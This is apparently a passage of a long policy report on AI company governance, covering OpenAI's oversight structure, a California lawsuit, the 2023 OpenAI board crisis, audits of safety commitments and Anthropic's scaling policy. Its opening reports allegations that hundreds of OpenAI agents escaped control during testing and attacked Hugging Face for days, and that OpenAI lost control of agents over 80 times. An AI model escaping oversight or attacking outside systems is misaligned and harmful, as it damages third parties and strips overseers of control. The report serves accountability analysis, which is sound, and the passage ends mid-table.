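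California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it, although the company had assured the public that it tested experimental models under constant oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

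These are one side's claims, and a court has yet to test most of them. The figure of 80 is harder to dismiss because it came from OpenAI, though a loss of control could mean anything from a blocked attempt to a real attack. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment but reported no reply in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. In the earlier investigation into users' safety, OpenAI told Condon that it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and would respond "constructively."

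Bonta describes this investigation quite differently, accusing OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, it is also a bad sign for the memorandum. OpenAI had promised him regular meetings and timely information about its operations, yet a year later he was asking a court for help.

The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and public nuisance statute. Neither is specific to charities, so Bonta could have brought much the same case against Meta or xAI. The suit is therefore better evidence that states can use consumer law against an AI company than that OpenAI's charitable structure works. The Foundation, which was supposed to hold the company to its safety mission, is also a defendant.

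The case could still give voluntary commitments more legal weight. Bonta argues in part that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. If the court agrees, a company could face penalties for misdescribing precautions that no law required it to take. That might lead some companies to keep their promises and others to publish fewer.

Defenders of the 2025 deal can fairly point out that a state officer can go to court, which would have been much harder under the December 2024 plan. Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general had a narrower role than before 2025, because the nonprofit controls less of the business, but might supervise it more closely in practice. The events of 2026 only partly support the second point. Bonta sued about four months after the attack, which is quick for a government, but a company can train and release another model in that time.

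### The Foundation and the four questions

The Foundation can stop a release through the SSC without first finding new directors or winning a vote on the company's board. Its authority is less certain over training and internal tests, which now look at least as dangerous as releases.

The Foundation also has a strong right to information. The company must give it reasonable access to staff, models and research free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. At Anthropic, the company makes the initial decision about whether to give the trustees what they ask for. But if OpenAI's managers didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told them, a committee that saw every report the managers received would have found out just as late. It could have found out sooner if it had its own staff to look for problems.

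The weakest point of the Foundation's control is its lack of independence from the company. Nine of its eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board; the exceptions are Christiano and Kolter. The Foundation's wealth also rises with the company's share price. That money belongs to the charity rather than the directors, but they can do more good with a larger endowment and may see this as a respectable reason to accept a risk. Anthropic's trust lacks this incentive because it has no stock to protect.

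Investors cannot easily end the Foundation's control. They have no vote on who sits on the Foundation's board, and the Foundation must approve any change to the company's charter that would particularly damage its special rights. The greater danger is that the Foundation's own directors will give those rights away, as the memorandum allows. Most of them also sit on the company's board, and after a listing they might conclude that outside control was holding the company back. They would have to notify Bonta's office, which would then have 21 days to review the plan and ask a court to stop it.

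## What happened when oversight bodies tried to act

Neither Anthropic's trustees nor the current OpenAI Foundation has yet fought its company's managers in public. The best evidence of how they would fare comes from three earlier attempts at oversight, two at Google and one at OpenAI. All three failed, but only OpenAI's board is known to have used a legal power against its chief executive.

### DeepMind's ethics board

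DeepMind, a London AI company, probably had its best chance to secure independent oversight before Google bought it in 2014. The year before, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google's summary of an account in The Economist's magazine 1843. Under the agreement, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI DeepMind might create. On paper, neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee has such broad power.

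DeepMind's ethics board was given control over AGI, but AGI had not been built. The public learned of the board only through a leak, although senior DeepMind staff later confirmed that it existed. Three years after Google bought DeepMind for $600 million (*DeepMind and Google*, 1843), The Guardian reported that the company still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever tried to act.

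DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*). Google could refuse because it owned DeepMind and paid for its computing power. The managers could have resigned, but would have had to leave their research behind.

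In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. Singh adds that an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work. It is unclear whether the earlier agreement on AGI survived.

Most of this comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Google may also have had an ordinary business reason to refuse, since few companies would keep paying for a laboratory they could not direct. None of these accounts describes Google overriding a particular safety objection, so the case is better evidence that owners are reluctant to give up control. Founders who want independent oversight can demand it while investors are competing for a stake, as Anthropic's founders did in 2021, but later they need the consent of the people who would lose power.

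### Google's advisory council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced on 26 March 2019, could advise Google but not overrule it. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, wrote that eight outside experts would consider difficult subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions.

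On 1 April thousands of Google employees circulated a petition against one council member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments on transgender people and immigration, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council because he did not think it was the "right forum," Mobile World Live reported. The council also included a drone company executive, which revived worries about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019).

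Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and apparently before it had met. In a note added to the original announcement, Google wrote that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment." Google could have replaced James or let employees nominate someone, but no contract or charter required it to have a council, so it gave up little by dropping the council altogether.

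The petitioners objected to the people Google had picked to advise it and were not asking the company to be less careful. Google needed its employees' goodwill more than it needed the council. No product or revenue was at stake, so the episode is weak evidence about what happens when outside advice conflicts with profit. It does suggest that an oversight body needs some support among staff, which OpenAI's directors lacked four years later.

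### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole business. Three of its six members worked at the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. The board could dismiss Altman by majority vote, and investors had no vote on who served on it.

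Sutskever had thought about proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. Under oath in October 2025, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). By then, several departures had changed the board's balance. After he raised his concerns with the independent directors, they asked for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other, and a similar memo about Brockman. He used disappearing messages because he feared a leak, and he kept the discussions from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end them.

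On Friday 17 November the four directors other than Altman and Brockman dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered the board's work. The board gave no examples. Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

Altman used his San Francisco house as the headquarters for his return. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a New Yorker investigation (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), describes lawyers working next to his bedroom and well-connected friends joining by video for hours a day. One adviser, the crisis-communications specialist Chris Lehane, blamed a coup by effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can and often worry about AI. The directors stayed largely silent, so the public heard mostly from Altman's side.

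The board also lost the support of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom it had chosen to replace Altman. She had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, but as interim chief executive she championed Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. After two days the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, who held the job for two days.

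More than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit (OODA Loop, *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*). Their open letter called for Altman and Brockman to return. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, openly backed Altman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), and offered jobs to staff who left. Altman later thanked Microsoft's executives, who he said "were ready to welcome all of us" (OpenAI). The job offers made the threat to resign believable. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's existing technology, so a team that moved there could probably have resumed much of the same work.

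Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee who had planned to sell $1 million of stock could have been left with shares in a collapsing company.

Still, the 90% figure probably overstates how many employees actively wanted Altman back. Once most of their colleagues had signed the letter, employees who refused risked being among the few left at the company, so someone with doubts about Altman could sensibly have signed anyway.

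Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. A charity that exists to benefit humanity might indeed have to sacrifice its business. But closing OpenAI would have made AI safer only if the work had stopped, and Microsoft's offer meant that the work would probably continue at a company with no charity in charge. The directors could therefore refuse to reinstate Altman and still lose control of the technology they were supposed to oversee.

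Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that these were not among them. He switched to supporting Altman's return. On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his.

The departing directors obtained an outside investigation of Altman, and he did not get his board seat back until March 2024. They had also wanted new directors who could oversee the investigation independently. But Farrow and Marantz report that the two who joined, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, were chosen after close conversations with Altman. He had texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to propose both men and suggest that Taylor handle the investigation. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on the new board.

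### Whether safety was the reason

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal."

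Toner's account differs less from this than the public argument suggests. In a podcast interview in May 2024, reported by Fortune (2024), she said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, including about the launch of ChatGPT, which the directors learned of from Twitter. She also said that after she co-published a paper in October 2023 that portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. She did not claim that a technical advance had alarmed the board.

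Sutskever testified that he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and that at one point he had told Altman he supported removing Toner. Altman therefore did not invent all of the opposition to her, though he may still have misled other directors about its extent.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a safety concern. A board plainly has a safety concern if it dismisses a chief executive because it fears a particular model. If it dismisses him because it can't trust what he says about safety checks, a reviewer may call that a breakdown in trust, while the directors may see it as a safety problem. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of "key decisions and internal safety protocols." Farrow and Marantz, who read Sutskever's memos, report that Sutskever accused Altman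 in them of deceiving executives and directors about safety protocols.

WilmerHale also concluded that the board had described its reasons accurately in its original announcement. There, the board said Altman's lack of candour had hindered the directors' work, which included safety. The directors evidently believed they could not oversee him properly, but it is much harder to establish whether he deceived them.

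One accusation in the memo shows why. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought the new GPT-4 Turbo model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board. This internal body reviewed models before release. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had believed Murati, and told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." He later told a jury that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to RTÉ, which makes his failure to check harder to excuse.

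Testimony at Elon Musk's 2026 trial against OpenAI supported the directors' general complaint but did not settle it. Murati said in a recorded deposition that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he had sometimes deceived her (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Altman blamed misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury decided the case on the timing of Musk's lawsuit, so it did not have to choose between these accounts.

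Several people who worked closely with Altman gave similar descriptions under oath, which is significant. But they are not fully independent witnesses, because much of what Sutskever told the directors came from Murati. Both also have competing interests because they now run rival AI companies, although Sutskever still owns a stake in OpenAI and would lose money if it were badly damaged.

The directors' motives have looked more suspicious because they briefly discussed merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that, on the weekend after the dismissal, the board held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner denies arranging the call and disputes that the others supported a merger, according to the Marketing AI Institute.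 Practical obstacles ended the talks almost immediately. Having just dismissed Altman, the board had obvious reasons to look for experienced managers, so the call is not good evidence that it dismissed him to help a competitor.

### What Toner and McCauley concluded

Business Insider reported that Toner and McCauley, in their Economist essay, stood by the dismissal but argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that outsiders must hold them accountable. They had been part of an unusually serious attempt at self-governance. OpenAI's founders had given a charity full legal control of the business, and its independent directors had no shares to protect. When the directors used that control, employees and investors reversed the decision within a week. Most companies give their directors less independence than OpenAI did, so there is little reason to expect them to do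 better.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, relying mainly on the WilmerHale review. They added that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" (Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024)). They also pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That explains why the launch wasn't expected to be important, but not why nobody told the board. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* objected that Altman would naturally be open with new directors, even if he hadn't been with the old ones.

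This reply is a better defence of Altman than of self-regulation. Critics of the old board could answer Toner and McCauley better by arguing that these directors did the job badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about losing Altman, a surprising misjudgement for somebody who worked with them every day. The memo named several people the directors could have interviewed, but he did not recall any discussion of interviewing them.

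The directors were even worse at explaining themselves. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, thought they meant well, but that even if they were right to fire Altman, they owed everyone with a stake in the company a clear and convincing explanation. Employees had to decide within days whether to support them, knowing little more than that Altman had not been candid. If the directors had questioned witnesses before firing him, persuaded Murati to stand by her complaints publicly and shown Microsoft some evidence, they might have kept enough support to survive.

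The directors had reasons for at least some of the secrecy. They were part-time and depended for evidence on Altman's subordinates, who might have suffered if he found out. Every extra interview increased that risk. Altman was also trying to remove Toner. If an ally had taken her seat, the board would have been split three to three and could no longer have dismissed him. But none of this explains why the directors gave no examples after 17 November, when he already knew they had dismissed him. Mowshowitz, who is generally sympathetic to them, still considered their silence a mystery six months later.

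The board's mistakes weaken the claim that no board could have succeeded. They offer less support for self-regulation, because a safeguard for a dangerous technology should not depend on part-time directors making no mistakes over a weekend. Caputo suggests protecting a company's safety staff from dismissal and having them report directly to the board, so that directors rely less on the chief executive for information. He still thinks outside regulation would be necessary.

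Microsoft's role is the strongest support for Toner and McCauley's case for government rules. Employees could defeat the board by moving to Microsoft, where the board had no authority. Moving there would not have let them escape a law that covered both companies, though they might have moved abroad. A regulator also would not need to be more popular than the chief executive, since it could block a dangerous release without removing him.

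The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas drew a different lesson in IAI's *We need to democratize AI*. They were alarmed that four people who answered to nobody could make such a decision and barely explain it. Giving the four more protection would have made this problem worse. Landemore and Tasioulas favoured a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests, rather than leaving AI companies to "the sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation".

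### Successes that nobody reports

These three cases are public largely because something went wrong. When managers agree to a delay that directors requested privately, the public may never hear about it, so readers who see only the public fights might conclude that oversight always fails. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested became widely known only because Kolter had to testify in Musk's lawsuit.

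Quiet failures are just as hard to see. DeepMind's ethics board may have met regularly and given useful advice, or it may never have met. A director who remembers what happened to Toner and McCauley may decide not to ask for a delay, which leaves journalists nothing to report. Nobody can therefore work out from the public record how often oversight succeeds.

None of the three disputes was about whether to release a particular model, the decision OpenAI's current committee has the clearest power to make. Using that power should be easier than dismissing a chief executive, because employees are less likely to revolt over a three-month delay, if someone explains it, than over losing their leader and a chance to sell their shares.

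## Audits of company promises

Boardroom fights are rare, but AI companies often make public promises, and outsiders can check many of them. Researchers have scored the companies on how well they kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and on how their safety frameworks compare with practice in other dangerous industries. The leading companies have mostly published what they promised to publish, though sometimes late. It is much harder to tell whether they follow what they have published.

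### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI did not sign. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and reporting publicly on what the models can and cannot do. The White House did not create a way to check whether the companies kept them.

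In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on them. A company earned a mark if its own published material showed that, by the end of 2024, it had done what the item described. News reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers, working separately, scored every company on every item. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

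OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 marks, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Meta 67%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps market the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. They shared it through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models.

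Security was the weakest area. Eleven companies got no marks for protecting their model weights, and the average score was 17%. The average is 23% in the paper's score table because Palantir has full marks there but none in the text. A zero is hard to interpret because describing defences in detail might help thieves.

Other marks were too easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many because they had no product that made either. Anthropic gained four marks this way, and without those four items it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%. Meta earned the child-protection mark for working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere.

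Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's voluntary association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Responsible Care, by contrast, was more likely to attract dirtier chemical companies. But the Forum's members are leading developers, with plenty of staff to write safety documents. Wang and colleagues also had no scores from before 2023, so they could not tell whether the commitments had changed what any company did.

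### The Seoul commitments

The promise companies made in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check because it had a deadline. According to the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would set out the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

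All five companies in this table signed in Seoul.

| Company | First framework | Met the deadline? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, days before the Seoul summit | Yes |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes, by a week |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Only with a draft |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their frameworks when they promised to do so. The commitment probably had more effect on companies such as Meta and xAI, which published only as the deadline arrived.

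Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

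The promise required more than publishing on time. A week after the Paris summit, the watchdog group The Midas Project concluded that most of the original signers, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept it, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve published frameworks with standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. A firm promise scored better than a phrase such as "may consider." Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The researchers counted only what was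 in the framework, so a company got no credit for good practices it described elsewhere.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, so most of them could improve a great deal by copying their rivals.

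Anthropic's total is the average of its scores in four areas: 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance. The governance score combines six parts with different weights.

| Part of governance | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% | 11.0 |
| Advice and challenge to managers | 20% | 39% | 7.8 |
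| Audits | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Oversight by the board and others | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 63% | 6.3 |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 3.6 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **48.7** |

Each part's score is also an average. Anthropic's 44% for decision-making is the rounded average of four scores: 50% on saying who is responsible for each risk, 0% on having a risk committee of managers, 75% on its rules for whether to go ahead with a model, and 50% on its plans for incidents.

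Under this method, a company can give up what may be its most expensive promise with little change to its total score. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025. Anthropic has since replaced that policy with one that drops its promise to pause unilaterally. The criterion on pausing when safeguards fall short makes up 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic got half marks on it. With no marks for that criterion and the same marks elsewhere, its total would have fallen from 34% to about 33%.

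A company could also earn high marks for an oversight body without showing that it was independent or hard to overrule. OpenAI got 90% for having a safety committee on its board, although most of the people who oversee its business also help to run it. Anthropic got 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, even though the founders and employees may together be able to overrule the trustees. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a framework described a process and could not tell whether the process was good.

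SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, because it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. It disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it was too generous to G42.

All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside testers publish. This is one of the more troubling results, and it does not depend on weights or fine judgements. Stelling and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear explanation, although both had promised in Seoul to explain publicly any change in their approach.

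### The AI Safety Index

The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from tests for dangerous capabilities to lawsuits over users' deaths. It drew on company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged their grades.

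The table compares the results with those of the other two audits.

| Company | White House items met | Framework score | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | D | F (0.65) |

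OpenAI's lower grade may reflect a very small change, because its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. xAI's decline looks more serious. The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and the company failed to answer the questionnaire for the first time since the first edition. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. Mistral came last, and neither it nor Z.ai had published the framework it promised for February 2025.

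In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, and the other five companies got D+ or lower, with Meta failing, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. The best grades have improved a little since then, but comparisons between editions are rough because the institute keeps adjusting what it measures. In 2026 it added the military use of AI and the companies' handling of serious incidents, so a company's grade could fall even if its conduct stayed the same.

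The experts were harshest about plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade in this area, a D+. One expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate."

The Future of Life Institute campaigns as well as audits. In October 2025 it organised an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of the 37 headings is whether a company has endorsed it, and another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. These are only two headings, but the experts can weight them as they like, and their individual grades are confidential.

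All three audits put Anthropic and OpenAI near the top, and the two that covered xAI put it well behind. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the audits share much of their source material. All three depend heavily on company documents, and the institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its grades on frameworks. The audits disagree more about Google DeepMind and Meta, whose scores are close on frameworks but far apart in the Index. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to what each audit measures. For example, Google DeepMind publishes more safety research, but Meta's framework was more explicit about how an attack might unfold.

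### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Some of the most valuable promises are not on any of these audits' checklists. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Computing power is probably an AI company's scarcest resource, so keeping such a promise is a bigger sacrifice than publishing a report.

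The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI already had. If the company had 100 units in 2023 and later had 1,000, it would still have to provide only 20 units for the research, or 2% of the new total. OpenAI never explained whether it would provide the computing power evenly over the four years or mostly at the end.

On the available evidence, OpenAI broke its 2023 promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and said it would spread the work across its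 other research groups. OpenAI could in theory have made up the difference by 2027, but outsiders could not check this without a dedicated team or published figures.

OpenAI still came first in the White House study, which used evidence up to the end of 2024. None of the study's 30 items concerned computing power. Under their own rules, Wang and colleagues were right to give OpenAI the mark for advancing safety research, because it had published such research. They did not give it the mark for empowering trust and safety teams, which only Google and Inflection earned.

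### Late and missing safety reports

Safety reports are easier to check, because anyone can compare the date of a report with the date of the model's release. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI went against a commitment in its own framework to share test results when it released Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI published the report about six weeks later. In the meantime, it replaced its draft framework with a final version that left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests were above those thresholds.

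Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google defended the delay by saying the first release was experimental. But the public could already use the model, so that label would matter little to someone harmed by it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, and told TechCrunch that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Whether this broke the White House commitments depends on how one reads them. The seven original signers made promises about models more powerful than the "current industry frontier," and the text gave GPT-4 as an example. The commitments probably covered GPT-4.1 if "current" meant July 2023. But if it meant the day of each release, OpenAI could exempt any model weaker than the best one available.

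Most releases by the leading companies come with a report, so these cases are exceptions. But the companies themselves decided whether a release counted as experimental or as part of the frontier, and they did so when they already had a product to launch.

### Models that only the company uses

A promise tied to public release may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. In the White House commitments, for example, the companies promised outside testing for "all major public releases" of their most powerful models. A company could keep that promise while its staff used an untested model for months to write code and run experiments.

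The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use. OpenAI admitted that the testers had finished only after "some period of broad internal use." The institute advised the company to assess the risks before its staff used a model widely.

OpenAI nevertheless ranked first in the Index on risk assessment because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the experts could not have known about it, and the C+ they gave was not a strong endorsement. Still, the company they rated best at assessing risk had missed a serious risk in models it had not released.

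Companies and legislators have begun to close the gap in rules on internal use of AI models, at least on paper. Google DeepMind has added internal use to its framework, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to cover it in theirs. Meta has said it will regularly assess whether its internal use of frontier models could cause a catastrophe and send the authorities a summary "as appropriate," which lets Meta decide when to send one.

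### How the companies respond to their scores

Google DeepMind's main objection to the first AI Safety Index was that the company's safety work went well beyond what the index captured. When Reuters asked xAI about the December 2025 edition, xAI replied with what looked like an automated message accusing the media of lying.

Google DeepMind has a point, because the institute acknowledges that it cannot see, for instance, how much a company spends on protecting its model weights, or easily measure whether staff take safety seriously. A company with careful engineers and few publications could score worse than one with a talented policy team. This could partly explain Google DeepMind's low score for its framework, which is vague about who makes decisions.

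But hidden practices can also be worse than published ones. The institute had to assume that official company reports were truthful. It could not verify Anthropic's and Meta's statements that they had put most of their frameworks into practice. Meta scored reasonably well for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but the experts marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. They knew about that case only because it had become public.

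Companies have also claimed more credit than the auditors would accept. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its White House promise to share information, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what was already public. They also gave Salesforce no credit for its programme that pays people who find security flaws, because the company did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta's reading has some basis, since published information does reach governments and other companies, but it would let a company count one document towards two promises.

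The Frontier Model Forum objects more generally to fixed standards. Stelling and colleagues report that it warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. But an auditor who accepted flexible thresholds for this reason could find every company in compliance while the whole industry became less careful.

AI companies could answer the complaint that their work is hidden by letting independent auditors see it, but few have promised to. G42 committed to yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic committed to a review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written the required report on a model without judging whether the model was safe.

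## What companies did when their safety rules became costly

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development of models it could not make safe. The same week, it refused to lift its limits on how the US military could use its models. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed their training at some cost. A company's own rules, the law, publicity and commercial interest can each explain decisions like these. They often favour the same choice, so a rule's effect is clear only when the company followed it against its other interests.

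### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause the training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. It wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Models at the time were at ASL-2, and a model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

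Anthropic weakened its safety promise in two steps. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes how an exception in the footnotes grew.

| Version | Promise if safeguards fell behind | Exception for careless competitors |
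| --- | --- | --- |
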